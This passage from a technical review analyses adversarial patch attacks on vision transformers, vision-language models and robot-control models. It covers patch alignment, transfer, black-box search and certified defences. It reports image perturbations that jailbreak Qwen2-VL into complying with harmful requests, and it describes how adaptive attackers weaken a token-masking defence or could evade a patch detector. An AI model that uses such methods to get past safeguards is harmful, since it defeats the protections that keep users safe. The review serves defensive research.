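|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 30.6 |
| 1 pixel | 2.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
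| 16 pixels | 29.15 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 32 pixels | 18.19 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1 pixel along both axes | 2.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 21.23 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

A shift of one pixel destroys the attack on all four models. On the transformers, a shift of 16 pixels, which is exactly one grid step, does less harm than a shift of one. The reason is the way a patch becomes a token:

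$$t=\sum_{u}W_u\,x_u+p$$

Here x_u is the colour of pixel u in the patch, W_u contains the learned weights for that pixel, and p is the vector for the patch's position in the grid. After a one-pixel shift, 240 of the 256 changed pixels are still in the same image patch, but the model multiplies each colour by the weights for the neighbouring pixel.

If four pixels in a row have weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, the attacker can choose the colours 1, 0, 1 and 0, which give a weighted sum of 2. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the first pixel shows the original image again, say a grey of 0.5, and the sum becomes 0.5 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1.5. The attacker still controls three of the four pixels, but the token moves in the opposite direction.

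After a shift of 16 pixels, each pixel in the patch is again multiplied by the weights it was optimized for. Only the position vector and the part of the photograph under the patch are different. Gu and colleagues call the patch "highly effective" after this shift. That is fair for DeiT-tiny, where the patch keeps almost half its fooling rate, but on DeiT-small it keeps only about a seventh.

A perturbation also becomes less effective the farther it is moved from the patch it was computed for. Fu and colleagues computed a perturbation for the central patch of an image and applied it to each of the other patches in the same image, averaging the results over 128 images. It did noticeable damage in neighbouring patches but little in distant ones. One possible reason is that neighbouring positions have similar position vectors.

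Larger patches are also sensitive to small shifts. Gu and colleagues tested squares of 112 by 112 pixels, which cover a quarter of the image. On DeiT-small, these squares had a fooling rate of 34.5% after a shift of 16 pixels, but only 5.25% after a shift of four pixels.

### Computing a patch for an unaligned position

Gu and colleagues placed the square at random and then optimised its colours. Random placement lowered DeiT-small's fooling rate from 61.5% to 47.9%, a much smaller drop than the one-pixel shift caused. Few of these squares can have lined up with the grid by chance. With 16 possible offsets along each axis, one position in 256 is fully aligned, and about 12% are aligned along at least one axis.

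The two results are compatible because the attacker knows the offset only in the random-placement test. There, the attacker can choose colours that suit the offset. In the shift test, the attacker computes the colours for one set of weights and the model then applies another. Aligning the patches with the grid therefore strengthens the attack by about 14 percentage points on this model, but the attack loses nearly all its effect if the attacker doesn't know the offset.

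The loss of 14 points does not contradict the results of Fu and colleagues, whose attack on DeiT-small became stronger when it spread about 251 pixels over four patches. Their attacker chose which patches to use and which pixels to change in each. A misplaced square also reaches up to four patches, but its position determines which pixels the attacker controls, and it often covers only a thin strip of some patches.

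### Printed patches

With a printed sticker, the attacker usually can't know the offset. Suppose a photograph shows a scene two metres wide and the system shrinks it to 224 pixels. Each pixel covers about 9 millimetres, so a sticker the size of one image patch would be 14 centimetres wide, and moving it by less than a centimetre would ruin the attack. If the attack uses several patches, the picture must also be at the right scale. If two patches are 200 pixels apart, enlarging the picture by 1% moves them two pixels further apart, so they can't both stay aligned.

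Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, tried to remove the need for exact placement by creating a patch that would work at any position in any photograph. The method, G-Patch, trains a small generator network that turns random numbers into a square pattern. During training, the program pastes the square at random positions in photographs and adjusts the generator, but not the target model, to raise the probability that the model gives to a chosen class.

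The next table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of images originally classified correctly that the model assigns to the chosen class.

| Square, in pixels | Area in image patches | Share of image | ViT-B | ViT-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 by 48 | 9 | 4.6% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 by 64 | 16 | 8.2% | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 by 80 | 25 | 12.8% | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

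G-Patch avoids the placement problem by using a far larger area. When the 80-pixel square is misaligned with the grid in both directions, it touches 36 image patches and completely covers 16 of them. These results don't show whether one or two patches could work at any position, because even the smallest square has the area of nine patches, and it rarely succeeds on the two plain transformers.

Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on almost half of the images with squares at random positions, so Shao overstates the problem by writing that earlier attacks on vision transformers require perfect alignment. Shao also doesn't compare the generator with a square optimised directly over many positions, so it isn't clear that the generator is necessary.

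Swin-B is the easiest of the three models to fool here, whereas Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as convolutional networks. Both findings can be true, because Gu and colleagues changed one patch on one image and accepted any wrong label. Swin's local attention may limit the effect of one small patch without protecting the model from a large, conspicuous pattern.

In the physical test, Shao printed patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, put them beside objects and photographed the scenes with a phone. The target was ViT-B, and the photographs include indoor and outdoor light, slanted camera angles and a bent sheet. Shao shows examples in which the attack worked but gives no success rate, so the test shows that a printed patch can work but not how often. In the digital tests, changing the patch's overall colour hardly mattered on ViT-B (91.6% before and about 91% after), which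 should help when printers reproduce colours inaccurately.

### Other images and other models

A patch computed for one image rarely works on another. When Gu and colleagues transferred single patches between images, the fooling rate was 2.1% on DeiT-small and 6.4% on DeiT-tiny. Even with squares of 112 by 112 pixels, the rates were only 13.4% and 21.5%. These rates are higher than those after shifting the patch by a few pixels on its original image, so changing the image apparently weakens the attack less than misplacing the patch.

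Transfer between models is weaker still. Patches computed for another network fooled DeiT-tiny on about 2% of images, and DeiT-small and the two ResNets on 0.3% or less. For the two transformers, these rates are almost the same as those for patches computed for the target model but shifted by one pixel.

An attacker who lacks the model's weights could train a substitute model and compute the patch on that, but a single patch made this way would almost never fool the real model. Attacks that change a larger area may transfer better.

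Such poor transfer isn't surprising, because an attack on one image only has to outweigh that image's content. Gu and colleagues could recognise objects or parts of objects from the target class in patches optimised over a set of images and all positions, on both DeiT and ResNet, but not in patches made for a single image and position.

A pattern that must work on any image usually needs more area than one computed for a single image. In Lovisotto and colleagues' targeted test, one aligned patch computed for each image produced the chosen label on ViT-B in 42.7% of cases, while Shao's universal square, with nine times the area, succeeded in 6.7%. The two studies chose their target classes differently, and Shao's square also had to work at any position. Parekh's seven universal patches for captions suggest that fixing the positions greatly reduces the area needed, but the attacker must then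 again place each patch exactly on the grid.

### Attackers who see only outputs

An attacker without the model's weights can still query it and keep the changes that help. Lovisotto and colleagues compared their gradient attacks with Patch-RS, the patch version of the random search Sparse-RS. Patch-RS needs only the model's scores. All the attacks changed one 16-by-16-pixel square. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with the strongest gradient attack on each model in the last column.

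| Model | No attack | Random search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 73.5 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 65.9 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-tiny | 69.4 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 57.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 71.2 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 49.0 |

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that attacks without gradients can't properly exploit the weakness in the attention weights. That fits the slow start of the softmax, where a small increase in a patch's attention score barely raises its attention weight and so gives a random search little signal for keeping the change.

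Random search uses no gradients, but it often fools at least some models by changing one patch. When the results are converted to fooling rates, it succeeds on 41% of images with ViT-B and 75% with ViT-tiny, compared with 12% with ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues, however, had dismissed such attacks as too weak.

With a hard-label model, the attacker sees only whether the answer changed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, start with an image that the model already misclassifies because of heavy noise, then remove as much of the noise as possible:

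1. Add random noise to the whole image, and increase it until the label is wrong.
2. Divide the image into large squares, 56 by 56 pixels in the main tests.
3. Remove all the noise from the square that contains the most, and query the model.
4. If the label is still wrong, leave the square clean. If the correct label returns, put the noise back and don't try that square again at this size.
5. After trying every square, halve the side length and repeat with the squares that still contain noise, down to 7 by 7 pixels.

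The squares don't follow the grid, because Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's patch size. They aim for a small distance between the original and altered images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a small ViT, the method reduced the median distance from 96.25 to 15.10. Changing all 768 colour values of one image patch from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 27.7, so an attack on one patch can count as a larger change than faint noise spread over many patches.

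Shi and colleagues observe that the remaining noise concentrates on a few squares. They don't count these squares, but their query numbers allow a rough estimate. On the small ViT, the method used an average of 121 queries when it stopped at squares of 14 by 14 pixels and 247 when it continued to 7 by 7, so it tried about 126 of the smallest squares. Four of these fit into one 14-pixel square, so noise must have remained in about 32 of the 256 larger squares, or 12% of the image. The last step removes some of this noise, but probably still leaves it in far more than one or two patches.

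Later black-box attacks also have other goals. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) tests attacks on two base-size ViTs when some queries count more heavily against the attacker's budget than others, and also measures success by total distance. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a patch budget. Its attack uses a detector's scores to search for the position and colours of an adversarial patch, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. It suppressed many detections on the transformer YOLOS and on convolutional detectors, with a trade-off between the number of queries and the patch's size. But the patch is a contiguous region of adjustable size, so its area doesn't translate into a number of grid squares.

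### The cost of dropping each condition

The effects in the table can't be added or multiplied, because the rows use different models and measures, and G-Patch removes several conditions at once.

| Condition dropped | Test | Condition met | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of a finished patch | One-pixel shift, DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | 61.5% fooled | 0.3% fooled |
| Same grid square | Shift of one grid step, DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | 61.5% fooled | 8% fooled |
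| Alignment, with the position still known | Patch optimised at a random position, DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | 61.5% fooled | 47.9% fooled |
| Known image | Patch moved to another image, DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | 61.5% fooled | 2.1% fooled |
| Known model | Patch made for another model, DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | 61.5% fooled | At most 0.3% fooled |
| Known image and position | Chosen label on ViT-B, Lovisotto and colleagues and Shao | 42.7% with one patch | 6.7% with the area of 9 patches, 97.1% with 25 |
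| Gradients | Random search with one patch, ViT-B, Lovisotto and colleagues | 0.1% robust accuracy | 49.8% robust accuracy |
| Gradients and scores | Noise removal on a small ViT, Shi and colleagues | No matching test | Noise on up to about 12% of the image (estimate) |

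## Which defences hold when the changed patches are few but scattered?

Defences can guarantee a correct label on many images when the attacker changes one contiguous region, but the guarantee weakens quickly when the same area is split into separate patches. One method certifies 38% of ImageNet images against a square as large as four image patches, but none against four image patches spread across the image. Defences that need less computation offer no guarantee. One stops almost every standard attack but fails against up to a third of attacks designed to get around it.

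### Flattening the attention

An attacked patch can dominate an attention head because the softmax exponentiates its score. Gu and colleagues weaken this effect by dividing every score by a temperature T greater than 1:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/T}}$$

In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a score lead of 8 gave the attacked patch 94% of the attention. A temperature of 2 halves that lead to 4, which reduces the patch's share to 22%. To get back to 94%, the attacker needs a lead of 16.

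Together, scattered patches regain part of the attention that each loses to smoothing. At a temperature of 2, three patches whose attention scores each lead by 8 get 46% of the attention between them, and seven get 67%. Smoothing also reduces differences that the model needs. A clean patch that normally has four times the weight of an ordinary one has only twice the weight at this temperature.

The attacker can also still use the values that a patch passes on, as in the attack on MLP-Mixer.

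Gu and colleagues report gains at several temperatures and say that smoothing rarely lowered clean accuracy, but they show the gains only in a chart. They don't say whether they computed new patches against the smoothed models. If they reused the old patches, part of the gain may come from changing the model after the attack, since a finished patch depends closely on the model it was made for. A white-box attacker could run the usual attack on the smoothed model, because smoothing doesn't block the gradients.

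### Silencing influential tokens

When Zhang and colleagues set the most influential 5% of image tokens to zero, they were also testing a defence for vision-language models, which they call Gradient Token Masking. It needs no training and no knowledge of the attacker's goal. To rank the tokens, it uses h₁, the vector in the model's last layer from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The score of image token e_j measures how strongly a small change to that token would alter the length of h₁:

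$$s_j=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert\big\rVert$$

A simpler ranking uses the probability of the first word, but that probability reveals little about the attack when the attacker's response begins with the word the model would have used anyway. In such cases, 30.91% of attacks succeeded with the simpler ranking and 24.55% with the ranking by h₁.

The defence stopped every attack that used the fixed square of 80 by 80 pixels. For attacks that used the movable square of 320 by 320 pixels, it reduced the share that produced the exact string from 48.18% to 13.64%.

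Zhang and colleagues didn't test scattered image patches. In LLaVA-1.5, 5% of the tokens is about 29, so the defence could suppress seven attacked patches if their effects stayed in their own tokens. However, the image encoder mixes information between patches before the defence acts.

The tests included attackers who knew the defence. These attackers faintly changed the whole image to make Qwen2-VL comply with harmful requests. One added a penalty to spread the attack's influence over more tokens. Another applied the masking at every attack step, so that the perturbation had to work without the silenced tokens. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

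| Limit per colour value | No defence | Defence, standard attack | Defence, influence spread | Defence, masking at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73 | 0.91 | 4.55 | 19.09 |
| 64/256 | 68.18 | 0.00 | 26.36 | 31.82 |

The defence still helps, but much less than the standard test suggests. A better attack would probably succeed more often, since even without a defence this one did worse at the looser limit, which permits every change the tighter one does. A third strategy, which replaced the masking with a smooth approximation, made no real progress in 10,000 steps, but that is a failure of the optimiser and poor evidence that the defence is secure.

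Zhang and colleagues describe virtually no loss on clean images with their defence, but in their appendix, Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on a test of very small objects fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. The defence adds little computing time, raising the average from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds per answer. DiffPure, which regenerates the image with a second model, stopped more of the attacks that used movable squares, but it took 7.22 seconds and often garbled text in the image.

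### Detecting a patch in a robot model

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) look for a patch's effect inside models that control robots. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. They then add and remove an adversarial patch and select the feature whose activity most consistently tracks the patch's presence.

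A separate linear detector estimates from the average of all token vectors whether a patch is present. When it raises an alarm, the defence changes every token vector h to

$$\tilde h=h-\lambda z d$$

where z is the feature's activity, d its direction and λ the strength of the correction, usually 0.2 to 0.3. The method therefore doesn't need to find the attacked tokens or know how many there are. That could be useful against scattered patches, but the experiments used only single patches.

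The table shows the task completion rates of two robot models, in per cent. In the intermittent attacks, the patch appeared for three or ten periods of ten frames each.

| Patch visible | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defence | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Three periods | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Ten periods | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
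| Throughout | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The largest gain, from 26.0% to 32.4%, is 32 more successes in 500 attempts. The other gains are small enough to be due to chance. When the patch stays in view, as a sticker on a table would, the defence doesn't help and may do harm. Constant suppression also lowers π0.5's success rate without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%.

Horiba and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the detector. Such an attacker could add a term to the loss that keeps the detector's output below the alarm threshold. Detection also depends on the kind of patch used in training. After training on adversarial patches, the detector flagged every frame with a square of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a white square and 2% with a black one.

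### Several patches without a guarantee

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, test a defence against several adversarial patches at once. Their vision transformer applies a median filter to regions that seem corrupted, replacing outlying values with more typical ones from their surroundings. With four adversarial patches, each covering 1% of the image (about the area of two image patches), the model kept 46.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% on clean images.

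This accuracy is much higher than the near-zero accuracy of plain vision transformers when an attacker changes four image patches. But it was measured under one family of attacks, and an attack designed around the filter could lower it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that stronger attacks had already broken several patch defences that lacked a proof. A certified defence avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every attack within a stated budget, including ones not yet invented.

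### Voting on narrow columns

Salman and colleagues make many copies of an image, each showing one vertical column and hiding the rest. A vision transformer trained on such columns classifies each copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. On ImageNet, the columns are 19 pixels wide and wrap around at the edge. One starts at each of the 224 horizontal positions, giving 224 votes.

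A patch can influence only the copies in which it is at least partly visible. If the patch is m pixels wide and the columns are b pixels wide, that is at most

$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

copies. For an image patch of 16 pixels, Δ = 16 + 19 − 1 = 34. In the worst case, all 34 copies switch from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to its rival, so the lead shrinks by 68. If the winner leads by more than 68 votes, no filling of that patch can change the result, however much the attacker knows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the winner is correct and the lead is large enough.

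Salman and colleagues consider only one contiguous patch, but their argument extends to K patches that are far enough apart horizontally to touch different copies. The attacker can then influence KΔ copies, so the lead must exceed 2KΔ. The next table applies this rule to their ViT-B. The 38.3% is their published result, and the limits in the other rows come from comparing the required leads with those for the patch sizes they tested.

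| Changed area | Copies touched | Lead needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image patch | 34 | More than 68 | At least 43.8% |
| One square of 32 by 32 pixels | 50 | More than 100 | 38.3% |
| Two separate image patches | 68 | More than 136 | At most 34.3% |
| Three separate image patches | 102 | More than 204 | At most 34.3% |
| Four separate image patches | 136 | More than 272 | 0% |

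The square of 32 by 32 pixels has the same area as four image patches. It touches 50 copies, while four separate patches touch 136 of the 224, which is more than half. The attacker could therefore win the vote even if all copies originally agreed. Seven patches, one in every second column of the grid, touch every copy.

The difficulty of certification depends on the patches' horizontal spread, not on the number of patches itself. Four patches stacked in one column of the grid touch the same 34 copies as a single patch, so they are no harder to certify against. But a defender who doesn't know the arrangement has to assume the one that touches the most copies.

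Narrower columns would help only a little. With columns one pixel wide, a patch would touch 16 copies and the method could in principle tolerate six separate patches, but a classifier that sees a single line of pixels would hardly recognise anything. Widening the columns to 37 pixels raises ViT-B's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%, but three separate patches then touch 156 copies, which is too many for the method to tolerate.

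Salman and colleagues also tried showing square blocks instead of columns. With blocks of 55 by 55 pixels, there are 50,176 votes and one image patch can change 4,900 of them, so the rule allows up to five separate patches if the vote is nearly unanimous. But against one contiguous patch, certified accuracy on ViT-B was up to five points lower with blocks than with columns.

Global attention helps a single patch mislead a vision transformer, but it also helps this defence. The model can drop the tokens of hidden areas and combine information from the few that remain. With 19-pixel columns and an adversarial patch covering 1% of the image, ViT-S has a certified accuracy of 36.8%, compared with 22.8% for ResNet-50.

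The guarantee comes with lower clean accuracy and slower inference. An ordinary ViT-B classifies 81.8% of clean images correctly, about 12 points more than the smoothed version. It processes 1,024 images in 0.95 seconds, while the smoothed version takes 31.5. Using only every tenth column cuts the smoothed version's time to 3.2 seconds and lowers its certified accuracy against the 2% square from 38.3% to 36.9%.

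### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* hides small parts of the image instead of nearly all of it, and works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The classification then has three steps:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the result. If all labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree, return that label.
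3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label from the first step.

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, at least one first mask hides it and produces the correct label, so the first-step predictions can't all be the same wrong label. In the second step, a wrong minority label fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the mask that produced it has already removed the patch.

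On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square placed anywhere and covering 2% of the image. The smoothed ViT-B has a certified accuracy of 38.3% against a square of that size.

The number of masks depends on their size and spacing. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, the spacing s and mask width m are

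$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

A 16-pixel patch and six mask positions per axis give 36 square masks, each 50 pixels wide. The proof holds for any set of masks that covers every permitted attack, so it extends to several patches. Each mask must then consist of several squares to hide all the patches at once.

If the attacker can change only patches on the model's grid, the defender can use squares that fit the grid exactly. The calculation below compares the two choices. The hidden share is the largest share that a pair of masks can cover.

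| Changed patches | Masks from 36 large squares | Image hidden | Masks from 196 grid squares | Image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 10% | 196 | 1% |
| 2 | 630 | 20% | 19,110 | 2% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 30% | 1,235,780 | 3% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 40% | 59,626,385 | 4% |

These counts cover only the classifications in the first step. Large squares require fewer classifications but hide so much of the image that the classifier will make more mistakes. Grid squares hide very little, but with four patches the defender has to try the same 60 million sets that make an exhaustive search impractical for the attacker.

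Losing a few patches is usually harmless to a vision transformer, as the tests with noise and blur showed. But the defender doesn't know which patches to remove, and the guarantee requires a correct label for every possible choice of patches.

### Recent certificates and generated text

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called *PatchCleanser* the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image, so the 62.1% figure is a reasonable benchmark. However, it dates from 2021 and applies to one square, not to scattered patches, and newer methods may have improved on it.

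Some work, including *PatchCleanser*, considers two patches. *MRCert* (2026) studies certification on vision transformers for images that an attacker may already have altered. It notes that three model variants can't handle two patches. These models compute their features from small regions of the image, and the masks needed against two patches would affect every region.

All four certified methods apply to labels, not to generated text. *PatchDEMUX* extends double masking to classifiers that can give an image several labels, but those labels still come from a fixed list. Double masking can't be applied directly to whole captions, because a captioning model may describe even an unattacked image in different words under each mask, and the captions would then rarely agree.

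It could still certify the answer to a yes-or-no question about the caption, such as whether it mentions a gun. If the captioning model always gives the same output for the same input, asking that question makes it a two-label classifier. A defender could then guarantee that one patch can't change the defended answer from no to yes, provided the clean image's caption doesn't mention a gun under any pair of masks. Against seven scattered patches, as in CaptionFool, the first step would require about 8.3 million captions per photograph, even with only 36 large squares.
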